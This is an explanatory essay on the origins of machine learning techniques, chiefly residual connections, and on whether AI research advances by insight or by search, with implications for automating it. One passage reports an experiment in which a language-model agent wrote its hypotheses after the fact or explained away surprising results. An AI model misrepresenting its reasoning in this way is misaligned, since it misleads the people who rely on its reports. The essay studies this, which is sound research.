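# Where key machine learning innovations originated, and what that implies for automating AI research

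## Background: neural network training and the techniques at issue

Machine learning is the part of computer science in which programs learn from examples, whereas older software followed rules a programmer wrote. Nearly all of today's leading AI systems are neural networks, which are machine learning models with very many adjustable numbers. Since about 2012, researchers have made lasting changes to these networks. The best known are residual connections, attention, the Transformer, dropout, batch normalization, the Adam optimizer and reinforcement learning from human feedback. Each counts as an innovation, meaning that it changed how people build models, train them or supply them with data, and that others adopted it because it improved results or cut costs.

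AI companies hope that AI systems will invent the next training methods. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI gave March 2028 as its target for an automated AI researcher. How soon AI systems can invent such methods may depend on how people invented the earlier ones. The inventors may have had a good reason to try the method that worked, or they may have tried many methods and kept the best. AI systems that can run experiments cheaply are well suited to the second approach. Finding good reasons in advance is a different skill, which they may acquire at a different time.

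### How a network trains

A neural network is a large formula whose adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, start at random values. The formula is made up of neurons, each of which multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. The neurons form layers, and each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs.

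A network with two layers of one neuron each can estimate the price of an apartment from its size. The input $x$ is the floor area in units of 50 square meters, and the output $y$ is the estimated price in units of $100,000. An apartment of 100 square meters ($x = 2$) sold for $500,000, so the correct output is 5. If the weights start at $w_1 = 0.5$ and $w_2 = 3$, the first layer computes $h = 0.5 \times 2 = 1$ and the second computes $y = 3 \times 1 = 3$. The estimate is $200,000 too low.

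The loss is a single number that measures how wrong the output is. A common choice is the squared error, which comes to $(3 - 5)^2 = 4$.

The gradient gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss changes as that weight rises. Backpropagation computes it by starting at the output and working backwards with the chain rule of calculus:

- The loss changes at a rate of $2(y - 5) = -4$ as $y$ rises.
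- Because $y = w_2 h$ and $h = 1$, the gradient for $w_2$ is $-4 \times 1 = -4$.
- Passing back through the second layer means multiplying by $w_2$, so the rate for $h$ is $-4 \times 3 = -12$.
- Because $h = w_1 x$ and $x = 2$, the gradient for $w_1$ is $-12 \times 2 = -24$.

Both gradients are negative, so raising either weight lowers the loss. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step against its gradient. With a step size, or learning rate, of 0.01, $w_1$ goes from 0.5 to 0.74 and $w_2$ from 3 to 3.04. The new estimate is about 4.5, and the loss falls from 4 to about 0.25.

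Real training repeats this over batches of examples, up to trillions of examples in total. *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, from the newsletter Understanding AI, describes the same procedure for a network that reads handwritten digits. The network's inputs are the brightness of each pixel, and its outputs are ten probabilities, one per digit. Researchers then test the network on examples not used in training, because a network with many weights can fit its training examples closely and still do badly on new ones, a failure called overfitting.

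The hand calculation also shows why deep networks are hard to train. The gradient was multiplied by 3 at the second layer on the way back to $w_1$. In a network of twenty layers, it is multiplied by roughly twenty such factors. If each factor is one half, the gradient shrinks to about a millionth of its original size by the time it reaches the first layer, and the early weights barely change. If each is 3, the gradient grows by a factor of billions, and the weі﻿ght updates become far too large. Researchers have put a lot of work into keeping this product in a usable range.

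Each multiplication or addition in these calculations is one FLOP (floating-point operation). Researchers use FLOPs to measure compute, the computing work or hardware that goes into training and experiments. The apartment network needs two multiplications per estimate, and large models need billions or more. Most of this work runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that Nvidia first sold for video games. GPUs carry out many small calculations at the same time, and backpropagation splits easily into such calculations.

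In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto trained the image-recognition network AlexNet on two gaming GPUs, hundreds of times faster than an ordinary processor would have allowed. AlexNet beat the previous year's winner of the ImageNet image-recognition contest by 10 percentage points. According to Understanding AI, it had few architectural differences from the networks that the French computer scientist Yann LeCun built in the 1990s. The big difference was size. AlexNet had 60 million weights, while a network that LeCun described in 1998 had 60,000. Training a network that large required both GPUs and a data set of more than a million labeled images, which nobody had in the 1990s.

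### Translation in 2014: encoder-decoders, baselines and ablations

A sentence can have any number of words, so a recurrent network reads one word at a time and updates a list of numbers, the hidden state, after each: $h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t)$, where $x_t$ is the current word and $f$ is the same function at every step. Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder–Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation*, joined two of these networks. The encoder reads the source text, and its final hidden state becomes a fixed-length summary. The decoder then produces the translation word by word from that summary, its own hidden state and the last word it produced. The summary is the same length whether the source text has five words or fifty, a bottleneck that attention later removed.

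Cho and colleagues used their network only to score phrases inside an older, statistical translation system. A few months later, Sutskever, Vinyals and Le at Google used a larger version to do the whole translation from English to French in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (2014). Their networks were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), a recurrent design from 1997 that retains information over many steps. Each had 384 million weights and represented a sentence as 8,000 numbers.

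"Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks" shows how the field tests an idea. Researchers measure a new method against an existing one, called the baseline. Here the baseline was a statistical system that scored 33.3 on BLEU, a measure of how closely a machine's translation overlaps with a human one. Five LSTMs working together scored 34.8, which beat the baseline but fell short of the best published system on the same test, at 37.0. The size of an advance therefore depends a good deal on the comparison its inventors choose.

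An ablation is an experiment that removes or changes one part of a system to see what that part contributes. Sutskever and colleagues had fed the source sentences to the network backwards. A single network scored 25.9 with the words in normal order and 30.6 with the order reversed. The full system beat its baseline by about a third of that gain, so without the reversal it would very likely have scored below the baseline.

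An ablation measures how much a part contributes but doesn't explain why. The three researchers suggested that reversal helps because it puts the first words of the source right next to the first words of the translation, which gives the gradient a short path between them and lets training start making progress. They said this explanation was incomplete. They had also expected reversal to help with the early part of each translation and hurt the later part, but long sentences improved as well, so they seem to have had a reason in advance that was partly wrong.

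Such comparisons take a lot of compute because each variant needs its own training run. Training took about ten days on a machine with eight GPUs, which processed 6,300 words per second. A single GPU processed about 1,700, so the same run would have taken more than five weeks. Compute therefore limits how many ideas a group can test, and a group with little compute has to choose them well.

Developers today train language models in stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, a model learns to predict text from a very large general collection. Post-training covers the later stages that shape the model's behavior and skills, such as learning from human feedback. This division is rough. In *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), the research group Epoch AI decided against sorting research tasks by stage, partly because tasks such as writing experiment code occur in every stage.

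### What automating the research would involve

Automated AI research means AI systems choosing, running and interpreting AI experiments with little or no human help. It would cover the steps that people carried out in the 2014 translation work: choosing a question (can a network translate on its own?), proposing a method (two LSTMs, with the input reversed), writing the code and spreading it over eight GPUs, running the training, and working out what the scores meant.

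Epoch AI has divided AI research much more finely, into six phases (decide, design, build, run, analyze, communicate) and more than sixty tasks. It modeled the list on O\*NET, a database of the tasks in about 1,000 American occupations that economists use to study automation. Each task has a rating from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement. Epoch AI acknowledges that the ratings are subjective and that future AI systems might make progress by routes unlike human research, which a list of human tasks would not cover.

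Researchers do not divide their time evenly among these stages. For *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) spoke to eight researchers. They considered hypotheses and planning vital, but their descriptions suggest that this work takes little time. Coding and debugging took far more, even for senior people. The interviewees disagreed about how much it would help to automate well-defined experiments. One thought it would cover 60% of their working time, while another estimated hours or days in a project of several months. A third noted that if an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks using tools such as a code editor) implements a new design and the design fails, the researcher still does not know whether the idea was bad or the agent made a mistake.

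Two years later, agents do much of the coding. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that people can give clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take an experienced researcher several days. The company sorted its agents' output by Epoch AI's phases and found that every category grew between January and August, though high-level planning was still a minimal share. That share proves little by itself, because a plan takes few words to write and, on Owen's evidence, little of a human researcher's time. OpenAI provides stronger evidence when it says that people still set the research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue, and that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully involved at least one human intervention.

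In outside tests, too, agents did better at some stages of research than at others. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars of compute. The agents did all of the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, had agents carry out the entire research process, from ideas through implementation and analysis to further rounds, and compared the results with a training method that people had recently invented. Newer models that had probably memorized that method still did not match it, which suggests that agents have trouble carrying out ideas as well as coming up with them.

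### The landmark techniques

The table gives the year in which each technique's best-known paper, or an early version of it, first circulated.

| Technique | Year | What it does | Institution on the best-known paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 2012 | Switches off randomly chosen neurons at each training step, which reduces overfitting | University of Toronto |
| Attention | 2014 | Gives the decoder a weighted view of every source word in place of one fixed summary | Université de Montréal, Jacobs University Bremen |
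| Adam | 2014 | Sets a separate step size for each weight from running averages of its past gradients | University of Amsterdam, University of Toronto |
| Batch normalization | 2015 | Rescales values inside the network by their average and spread over a batch of examples | Google |
| Residual connections | 2015 | Add the input of a group of layers to its output, so that the group only has to learn a correction | Microsoft Research |
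| Transformer | 2017 | Processes a sequence with attention and no recurrence, so that training can handle all positions at once | Google |
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | 2017 | Fits a scoring model to people's choices between outputs, then trains the main model to score well | OpenAI, DeepMind |

The last column needs the most caution because it records where the researchers behind a famous paper worked, which is weak evidence of where the idea came from. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published the best-known paper on backpropagation in 1986. As Understanding AI points out, their paper popularized the basic idea, but they were not the first to discover it.

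The encoder-decoder has a similar history on a shorter timescale. Sutskever and colleagues, at Google, credited Nal Kalchbrenner and Phil Blunsom as the first to turn a whole input sentence into a vector (a list of numbers). Cho and colleagues, most of them in Montréal, named the same 2013 work as the closest to their own. Kalchbrenner and Blunsom worked at the University of Oxford, but a reader who went by the affiliations on the two famous papers would credit Google or Montréal.

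## Insight and search as accounts of discovery

A discovery can come from insight or from search. In an insight-driven discovery, the inventor had a reason, before testing the technique, to choose it over the alternatives. In a search-driven discovery, people or machines test many candidates and keep what scores best. Thomas Edison used search when he tested hundreds of materials for the light bulb's filament (Simonton, 2013, *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention*).

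A chessboard puzzle shows how much searching an insight can save. Thirty-two dominoes, each the size of two squares, cover a 64-square board exactly. If someone removes two diagonally opposite corner squares, can 31 dominoes cover the 62 that remain? Trying every arrangement would answer the question but take a very long time. It is quicker to notice that the missing corners have the same color. Each domino covers one dark square and one light one, and the board now has 32 squares of one color and 30 of the other, so no arrangement can work.

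Most real discoveries are less clear-cut than the puzzle and less laborious than the filament, and the main theories of discovery differ over how to describe them.

### Blind variation and guided search

In 1960 the psychologist Donald Campbell argued that creative thought works by "blind variation and selective retention". According to *The structure of creative cognition in the human brain*, Campbell thought trial-and-error problem solving and natural selection share three ingredients: a source of variation, a consistent way of selecting, and a way to preserve what was selected. More trials, and more varied ones, should then make a useful innovation more likely.

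A researcher is "blind", in Campbell's sense, if their preference for some ideas has nothing to do with what will work. That preference may be strong, for instance out of habit, so "blind" does not mean random. Simonton measured this with three values between 0 and 1 for each idea: the chance that the person thinks of it, its usefulness, and how far the person knew of that usefulness beforehand. Their product is the idea's "sightedness". Suppose a researcher has an 80% chance of thinking of a method that works (usefulness 1), and a hunch rated 0.5 that it will. The sightedness is $0.8 \times 1 \times 0.5 = 0.4$. Without the hunch it is zero, so a lucky first guess counts as blind. Such a guess also fails the definition of insight-driven discovery, which requires a reason and not just a quick success.

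Simonton also concludes that the most creative ideas come from the least sighted thinking. But his formula rates an idea as more creative the less its inventor knew in advance, so the conclusion follows largely from the definitions and isn't evidence about how people found any particular technique.

In *The Processes of Creative Thinking* (1959), Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, also described problem solving as search, but search guided by heuristics, or rules of thumb. In their view, a person has a problem when they can recognize a solution but don't know how to produce one directly. They must generate candidates and test them, and intelligence consists largely in generating the promising ones early. Some chess programs of the mid-1970s examined a million or more branches (possible continuations of the game) before a move. Grandmasters also searched, but they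 seldom looked at more than a hundred branches, because they recognized tens of thousands of patterns that pointed to good moves and so ruled out nearly all the bad ones in advance.

The philosopher Maria Kronfeldner describes the whole range in terms of "coupling", the extent to which the knowledge people use to judge ideas also shapes which ideas occur to them. Kronfeldner (2009), in *Darwinian 'blind' hypothesis formation revisited*, uses the German chemist August Kekulé as an example. Kekulé's knowledge of chemistry helped him think of the benzene molecule as a ring, and then helped him evaluate that idea. Coupling was well above zero but below 100%, the level at which every idea would be right and none would need testing.

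Kronfeldner reserves "blind" for zero coupling, while Campbell later used it for any coupling below 100%. The two sides can therefore agree about what Kekulé did but disagree about whether it was blind. *A Neurocognitive Framework for Human Creative Thought* reports a broad consensus that human creativity is partly directed, so insight and search are best treated as two ends of a scale. The decision to reverse sentences in the 2014 translation network, apparently made for a partly wrong reason, belongs somewhere in the middle.

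### Whether insight is only hidden search

One objection is that what we call insight is just unconscious search. *Incubation and Intuition in Creative Problem Solving* recounts how the French mathematician Henri Poincaré pictured ideas as hooked atoms that collide at random until some hook together. A person who suddenly sees the answer may have unknowingly tried many combinations first.

The psychologist Wolfgang Köhler thought otherwise after watching chimpanzees on Tenerife in the 1910s. When a banana was out of reach, they would often pause and then fetch it with a stick or a stack of boxes in one smooth sequence. Köhler called this insight. Cziko (1995) replies in *Without Miracles* that the chimpanzees probably used trial and error during the pause, because they could not know which way of seeing the situation would help until they had found it. Köhler nearly conceded this when he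 wrote that people solving a geometry puzzle recognize the helpful extra line only after they have drawn it. Similarly, someone who thinks of the colors in the chessboard puzzle may first have tried several other ways of looking at the board.

The experimental evidence for hidden search is weak. If the mind tries out combinations during a break from a problem, a longer break should produce more insights. Kronfeldner cites 1995 experiments by Colleen Seifert and colleagues in which the length of the break made no difference. Insight became much more likely only when people had got stuck and then came across a chance clue. These results don't rule out unconscious trial and error, but they suggest that insight depends largely on something else.

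A second version of the objection, made by Campbell, is that the knowledge behind a good guess came from an earlier search by trial and error. This is hard to deny, since much of what Kekulé knew came from other chemists' experiments. Kronfeldner answers that earlier trials explain where the knowledge came from, but not how it makes good guesses more likely now. There is also a risk of stretching the word "search" until it covers everything. *Without Miracles* acknowledges that the theory that all knowledge grows by trial and selection can be put in a form that nothing could disprove.

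For forecasting the pace of research, the time and compute needed to reject a candidate matter more than whether insight and search are the same mental process. A researcher can think of a candidate and reject it in seconds, while the translation network took ten days to train. Rejecting 995 candidates mentally therefore takes far less time and compute than training 995 networks. Using knowledge from earlier researchers takes even less, because they have already done the work and anyone can reuse it.

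### What a good reason is worth

A simple model puts a number on that difference. Let $c$ be the cost of one test and $p$ the hit rate, which is the chance that a candidate chosen for testing turns out to work. The researcher pays $c$ for the first test. With probability $1 - p$ it fails, and they are back where they started. The expected cost $E$ of a discovery is therefore

$$E = c + (1 - p)E, \quad \text{which gives} \quad E = \frac{c}{p}.$$

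Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 in 1,000 of the candidates a researcher might test would work, and that a good reason narrows the field to a group in which 1 in 5 would. The expected number of tests falls from 1,000 to 5. If each test takes as long as the translation run, the expected time on one machine falls from 27 years to 50 days. The hit rate rises by a factor of 200, and $\log_2 200 \approx 7.6$, so the reason provides about 7.6 bits of information, where one bit is enough to halve a field of equally likely candidates.

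Finding a reason also takes work, and in this example it is worthwhile if it takes less work than running 995 tests. That leaves plenty of time to look for one when each test requires ten days of training. But if a test takes one second, as it may for a short piece of code, all 1,000 can be run in 17 minutes, and looking for a reason is hardly worthwhile. Reducing the resources needed for each test by a factor of 200 would save exactly as much as the good reason did. AI systems could therefore speed up research either by choosing better what to test or by making tests less resource-intensive, although replacing the researcher's labor with software does not remove the cost of GPU time.

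The model treats every test as independent, with the same chance of success, whereas people learn from failures. Even keeping a list of what has been tried helps. If exactly one of 1,000 candidates works and the researcher never repeats one, the average number of tests falls from 1,000 to about 500. Search also has a benefit that $c/p$ doesn't include. Simonton points out that because Edison tested hundreds of filaments rather than a dozen, there is more reason to believe that the one he chose was the best available.

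Research taste is skill at choosing problems and candidates worth testing, and it shows as a high hit rate. A researcher who tests only small, safe changes can also have a high hit rate, so comparisons between researchers have to account for the value of their successes. The model leaves out the choice of problem, which is often where taste matters most.

A lucky group can also appear to have good taste. If 1,000 groups each test one candidate, and each candidate has a 1 in 1,000 chance of working, the chance that at least one group succeeds is 63%. A successful group would have a perfect record after one attempt, and outsiders who saw only its paper would probably credit it with insight.

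### Four tests for a historical case

Four questions help to place a discovery on the scale.

1. How many candidates were tried? The count should include failures by other groups as well as the inventor's own.
2. Did the inventor state a reason before the test? A reason added afterwards cannot have guided the choice. It also has to be specific, because a reason that fits fifty other methods equally well doesn't single one out.
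3. Did later experiments uphold the reason? A method can work for reasons its inventor never thought of, in which case the original reason may have had little to do with the success.
4. Did others find the idea independently? If they did, the knowledge and tools of the time probably put it within reach of many people, and the discovery depended less on one person's taste.

A discovery looks like insight if the researchers tried few candidates and had a specific reason for their choice that later held up, and like search if they tried many without a specific reason. If they tried few and had no reason, it was most likely an accident, as with Alexander Fleming's discovery of penicillin.

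Insight and search describe how a particular inventor arrived at a technique, not the technique itself. Simonton gives the example of the Pelton water wheel, which two people invented separately in identical form. One adapted it from an earlier device, and the other discovered it through a lucky accident. The second inventor alone applied for a patent and received all the credit.

An experiment with an AI agent shows that the second question is not enough without the third. In *The Little Scientist*, Smith (2026) had a language model write programs that find recurring patterns in DNA. Before each attempt, the agent had to write down a hypothesis and predict the program's score, and afterwards it had to explain any difference between the predicted and actual scores. In the main phase, 17 of about 64 candidate programs improved on the best so far, and the final program beat a standard tool.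 Smith at first took these results as a sign that the hypotheses were helping.

Smith then ran an ablation, with the main comparisons registered in advance. The control was to ask the same model for 15 separate programs, with no memory of earlier attempts, and keep the best. That gave an expected score of 0.846, while the full procedure averaged 0.803 and processed seven to eight times as much text. Seven of ten versions of the procedure failed to beat a control of this kind. The best version was a loop that gave the model little more than the problem, the scoring method and its last attempt. Where the agent predicted its scores, 32% to 61% of the results fell inside the predicted range, depending on the version.

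Smith concludes that automated research of this kind is "sampling, selection, and remixing". The evidence comes from one task and one model, and the sampling was far from blind, since a single program from the control scored 0.76 on average. The model had presumably learned a lot about such programs in training, and this knowledge, rather than the written hypotheses, seems to have raised the hit rate. A historian with only the agent's notes would have found a reason stated before every test and attributed the result to insight.

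### The bias of published accounts

Human inventors leave a much thinner record than Smith's agent. Researchers mostly publish what worked, and they write papers to persuade readers that a method is worth using. They tend to leave out failed runs, which take up space and don't help persuade anyone. The usual format also puts the motivation before the experiments, whatever order they came in. These practices make the hit rate look higher than it was and make search look like insight.

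Smith reported the failures. Before the phase with 64 candidates, an earlier one with 236 stalled after 49 runs in a row without an accepted improvement. An account of only the successful phase would have left out almost four-fifths of the candidates. Smith also found that the agent, when told only to follow the scientific method, tended to write its hypothesis after the fact or explain away surprising results. People do this too, often sincerely, because a step that worked looks obvious afterwards.

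Inventors' recollections can fill some of the gaps, but they usually come years later, once the inventor knows which idea became famous. Kekulé published the benzene ring in 1865, and in 1890 he told the story of dreaming about a snake biting its own tail. Memories like this can obscure either careful reasoning or many failed attempts, because a dream or a lucky accident makes a better story. Notes, drafts, code and papers from before the result was known are better evidence, as are the records of rival groups that tried something else.

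## Residual connections and what counts as an origin

Four researchers at Microsoft published the best-known paper on residual connections in December 2015. A group in Switzerland had published a close relative seven months earlier, and one member of that group traces the idea to 1991. Part of the disagreement comes from using the word "origin" for four different events:

- the first statement of the idea
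- the first working version
- the version that spread, which other researchers copied
- the version that proved itself at scale, on a problem large enough to convince the field

Decades can pass between someone proposing an idea and anyone showing its value, and the length of that gap matters for forecasting. If the gap was long, more compute and data might have brought the advance forward more than better ideas would have. If the idea was proposed and shown to work at about the same time, coming up with it may have been the main constraint.

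### How a residual connection works

A plain group of layers turns its input $x$ into an output $F(x)$. A residual connection adds the input back:

$$y = F(x) + x.$$

Suppose the input is 10 and the best output would be 10.3. A plain group of layers has to produce the full 10.3, while a residual group only has to produce the correction, 0.3. If the residual group's weights are close to zero, it passes on the 10 almost unchanged.

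The addition also changes the gradient. In a plain network, the gradient on its way back is multiplied by $F'(x)$ at each layer. If that factor is 0.9 at each of 50 layers, then $0.9^{50} \approx 0.005$, so only about 0.5% of the signal reaches the first layer. With a residual connection the factor becomes $1 + F'(x)$. Over two layers with slopes $a$ and $b$, the product is

$$(1 + a)(1 + b) = 1 + a + b + ab.$$

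The 1 represents the identity path, which carries the signal past both layers at full strength and is still there after 50 layers.

The corrections have to stay small for this to work well. If each slope were still 0.9, the gradient would be multiplied by 1.9 at each layer and grow about 87 trillion times over 50 layers. With slopes of 0.01, it would grow only 1.6 times.

### The Microsoft experiments

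By 2015 researchers could get networks with tens of layers to start training by choosing the starting weights carefully and using batch normalization, which rescales values inside the network. But beyond a certain depth, adding layers made the results worse. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) showed this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. A plain 56-layer network had a higher error than a 20-layer one, even on the training examples. Overfitting can't explain that, since an overfitted network does well on its training examples.

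The result is odd because a 56-layer network should be able to do at least as well as a 20-layer one. It could copy the 20 layers and have the other 36 pass their input through unchanged. Training evidently failed to find this solution or a better one. Kaiming He and colleagues guessed that ordinary layers have trouble learning to pass their input through unchanged, and that learning a correction of zero would be easier.

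They then trained plain and residual networks in pairs on ImageNet. The two networks in each pair had the same number of weights and used practically the same compute per image, so the comparison isolated the effect of the residual connections. The figures are the share of images for which the network's top prediction was wrong.

| Layers | Plain network | Residual network |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 27.94% | 27.88% |
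| 34 | 28.54% | 25.03% |

At 18 layers, residual connections barely changed the final error, although the residual network learned faster. Increasing the depth to 34 layers raised the plain network's error by 0.6 percentage points and lowered the residual network's by 2.85.

The team's largest ImageNet network had 152 layers but needed fewer FLOPs per image than a well-known 19-layer network from the previous year. A combination of six residual networks won the 2015 ImageNet contest, with the correct label missing from its top five guesses for 3.57% of the test images, compared with 6.66% for one of the strongest entries of 2014. That margin also reflects batch normalization and the averaging of six networks, so the paired experiments are better evidence for the effect of the residual connection. More layers did not always help. On CIFAR-10, a 1,202-layer network trained without difficulty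 but did worse on new images than a 110-layer one, which He and colleagues attributed to overfitting.

Textbooks often present residual connections as a cure for vanishing gradients, the shrinking signal in the 0.9 example. Kaiming He and colleagues thought vanishing gradients were an unlikely cause of the trouble in their plain networks. They checked the gradients and found them to be a healthy size, which they attributed to batch normalization. Training three times as long did not remove the problem, and they left its cause to future work.

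### Earlier versions, 1988 to 2015

Connections that skip layers are much older. In 1988 Kevin Lang and Michael Witbrock of Carnegie Mellon University built a small network to separate two interlocking spirals, in which each layer fed all the later ones. These shortcuts had learned weights, so they did not carry the input through unchanged.

The unchanged path came from work on recurrent networks. In such a network, a gradient that travels back over 50 words is multiplied by 50 factors, as it is in a 50-layer network. In a 1991 diploma thesis, written in German at the Technical University of Munich under Jürgen Schmidhuber's supervision, Sepp Hochreiter analyzed how this makes gradients vanish or explode. The remedy was to let a neuron feed back into itself so that the factor is exactly 1.

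Hochreiter and Schmidhuber built this into the LSTM, which they published in 1997. Its memory cell follows the rule

$$c_t = c_{t-1} + i_t g_t,$$

where $c_{t-1}$ is the old content, $g_t$ is the proposed new content and $i_t$ is a gate, a learned number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of it to add. This has the form $y = x + F(x)$, with time steps in place of layers. Felix Gers and colleagues later added a "forget gate" that multiplies the old content, so that the cell can also discard it.

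Schmidhuber's group at IDSIA, a research institute in Lugano, carried the principle over to feedforward networks, in which information passes through a stack of layers once. Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber (2015), in *Highway Networks*, gave each layer two gates:

$$y = H(x) \cdot T(x) + x \cdot C(x).$$

Here $H(x)$ is what an ordinary layer would compute, the transform gate $T$ sets how much of it to use, and the carry gate $C$ sets how much of the input to keep. The paper's experiments used $C = 1 - T$. With an input of 10, $H(x) = 2$ and $T = 0.1$, the output is $0.1 \times 2 + 0.9 \times 10 = 9.2$.

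The group trained plain and highway networks of 10 to 100 layers on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Only the plain networks got much worse with depth. To keep the comparison fair, the group tried 40 random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, for each type. On CIFAR-10, a 19-layer highway network reached 92.24% accuracy, slightly above the 91.61% other researchers had reached with a more complicated two-stage training method. Both data sets are far smaller than ImageNet. The paper also mentions a 900-layer network that had not finished training.

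### Schmidhuber's priority claim

The residual network paper had become the most cited scientific article of the 21st century by 2025, according to Schmidhuber (2025), in *Who invented deep residual learning?* That article sets out a timeline in support of an earlier origin. The argument runs as follows:

1. In 1991 Hochreiter identified the vanishing gradient and a remedy, a connection with a weight of exactly 1.
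2. The LSTM put the remedy into practice.
3. A recurrent network unrolled over time is a deep feedforward network, so the LSTM's memory path already was a residual connection.
4. Highway networks brought gated residual connections to very deep feedforward networks in May 2015.
5. A residual network is a highway network with both gates fixed at 1, and it appeared seven months later.

Schmidhuber has a personal stake in the answer because he supervised the thesis and co-wrote the LSTM and highway papers. Still, the dates are right and the mathematics is mostly correct.

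Tracing residual connections to the LSTM depends most on unrolling, which treats each time step as a layer. An LSTM reuses the same weights at every step and receives new input each time, whereas a residual network has different weights in each layer and receives its input once. Gradients behave similarly in both, but eighteen years passed between the LSTM and highway networks, which suggests that the transfer was less obvious than it looks in hindsight. Another explanation for the delay is that hardly anyone had a reason to train a 100-layer feedforward network until GPUs and large data sets arrived.

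The plain residual layer is a special case of the general highway formula, because setting $T = C = 1$ gives $y = H(x) + x$. But Srivastava and colleagues trained only networks with tied gates, which always sum to 1 and so can never both equal 1. None of those networks could therefore include a plain residual layer.

Even if every step of the argument holds, it shows only that the idea existed earlier, not that the Microsoft team got it from there. *Astronomia ex machina* (2022), a history of neural networks in astronomy, says that He and colleagues simplified a highway network. Their own paper describes a different route, starting from the trouble with deep plain networks and citing older methods in numerical computing and image retrieval that work with residuals. It calls highway networks "concurrent" work. It cites the LSTM only for its gates and omits Hochreiter's thesis, so Schmidhuber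 can reasonably complain about the credit.

### The case for the Microsoft team

One argument for crediting He and colleagues is that they removed the gates, leaving a connection that had no weights of its own and that anyone could add to an existing network with a line of code. Researchers adopted it quickly. A month later, *Pixel Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016) used these connections in an image generator and listed the lack of extra gates as an advantage over earlier methods.

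Removing the gates from highway networks was not an obvious improvement. *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation* (Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber, 2016) compared the designs on a small language task using perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Plain layers scored 92.6, residual layers 91.3 and highway layers 79.1, so nearly all of the improvement over plain layers on this task came from the gates.

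The team can also claim partial credit for diagnosing the problem. Two of its members had reported the harm from extra layers in an earlier paper, and the paired experiments showed that the problem was in training, not overfitting. The credit is only partial because *Highway Networks* had documented the same harm.

The ImageNet results are the strongest part of the case. The Swiss group had trained very deep networks, but only on small problems, and it thanked Nvidia for donating the GPUs it used. Kaiming He and his colleagues showed that greater depth improved results on 1.28 million images in the field's most closely watched contest. Knowing that a method works on a hard problem helps other researchers a lot, because they would otherwise have to use their own compute to find out.

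It is less clear how much of that success depended on dropping the gates. Greff and colleagues trained 50-layer versions of both designs on ImageNet with about the same number of weights. The residual network's top five guesses left out the correct label for 7.17% of images, compared with 7.29% and 7.53% for two highway versions. The smaller gap is within the variation between runs. The comparison comes from the highway team, so it is not neutral, but it suggests that the identity path, which both designs have, accounts for most of the performance. A highway network trained by a group with Microsoft's resources might well have attracted similar attention.

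Separating the four meanings settles most of the dispute:

| Meaning of "origin" | Event | People |
|---|---|---|
| First statement | 1991 thesis, for recurrent networks | Hochreiter, Munich |
| First working version | LSTM in 1997 for recurrent networks; highway networks in May 2015 for very deep feedforward ones | Hochreiter and Schmidhuber; Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber |
| Version that spread | Residual networks, December 2015 | He, Zhang, Ren and Sun, Microsoft |
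| Proof at scale | 152 layers on ImageNet, December 2015 | The same team |

If only the ungated feedforward form counts, the Microsoft team would also get credit for the second row. On the broader definition, 24 years passed between the first statement of the idea and its demonstration at scale, and much of what changed in that time was the hardware and the data.

### Hyper-connections and the plain path in 2026

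Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company DeepSeek observed in *mHC* that the residual connection had kept its original form for a decade and become a standard part of large language models. Their paper is about replacing it.

Their starting point was hyper-connections, which a team at ByteDance had introduced in 2024. A hyper-connected network carries several parallel copies of the residual path, called streams, usually four:

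$$X_{l+1} = B X_l + C\,F(A X_l).$$

The rows of $X_l$ are the streams. $A$ combines them into one input for the layer, $C$ distributes the layer's output among them, and $B$ mixes them with one another. The network learns all three.

Because $B$ can be any matrix, the path is no longer an identity, and the old problem of multiplying many factors returns. In a model with 27 billion weights, Xie and colleagues found that the product of the mixing matrices could amplify a signal by a factor of almost 3,000, and training became unstable. They fixed this by requiring the entries of $B$ to be non-negative and every row and column to sum to 1. If two streams hold 10 and 2, and each keeps 90% of its own value and takes 10% of the other's, they become 9.2 and 2.8, so the total is still 12. With this constraint, the largest amplification was a factor of about 1.6. On a set of hard reasoning tasks,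 the model's score rose from 43.8 with plain residual connections to 51.0, with 6.7% more training time.

DeepSeek later used the method in two released models with 284 billion and 1.6 trillion weights, described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). But a later study, *On the Design of Hyper-Connections* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the mixing was largely unnecessary. In models trained with 15 billion weights, plain residual connections averaged 52.4 across five benchmarks, DeepSeek's version 55.0, and a version with no mixing, where each stream passes through unchanged, 55.4. Tencent has adopted the version without mixing in a preview of its Hy4 model.

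DeepSeek had a reason to keep the mixing, because in its ablation learned mixing alone accounted for 0.022 of the total 0.027 improvement in loss. But that experiment used unconstrained mixing and added the learned $A$ and $C$ only afterwards. Zhang and colleagues found that the constraint removes much of the benefit of mixing. They also found that either unconstrained mixing or learned reading and writing brings most of the gain by itself, so whichever part DeepSeek had added first would probably have looked like the important one.

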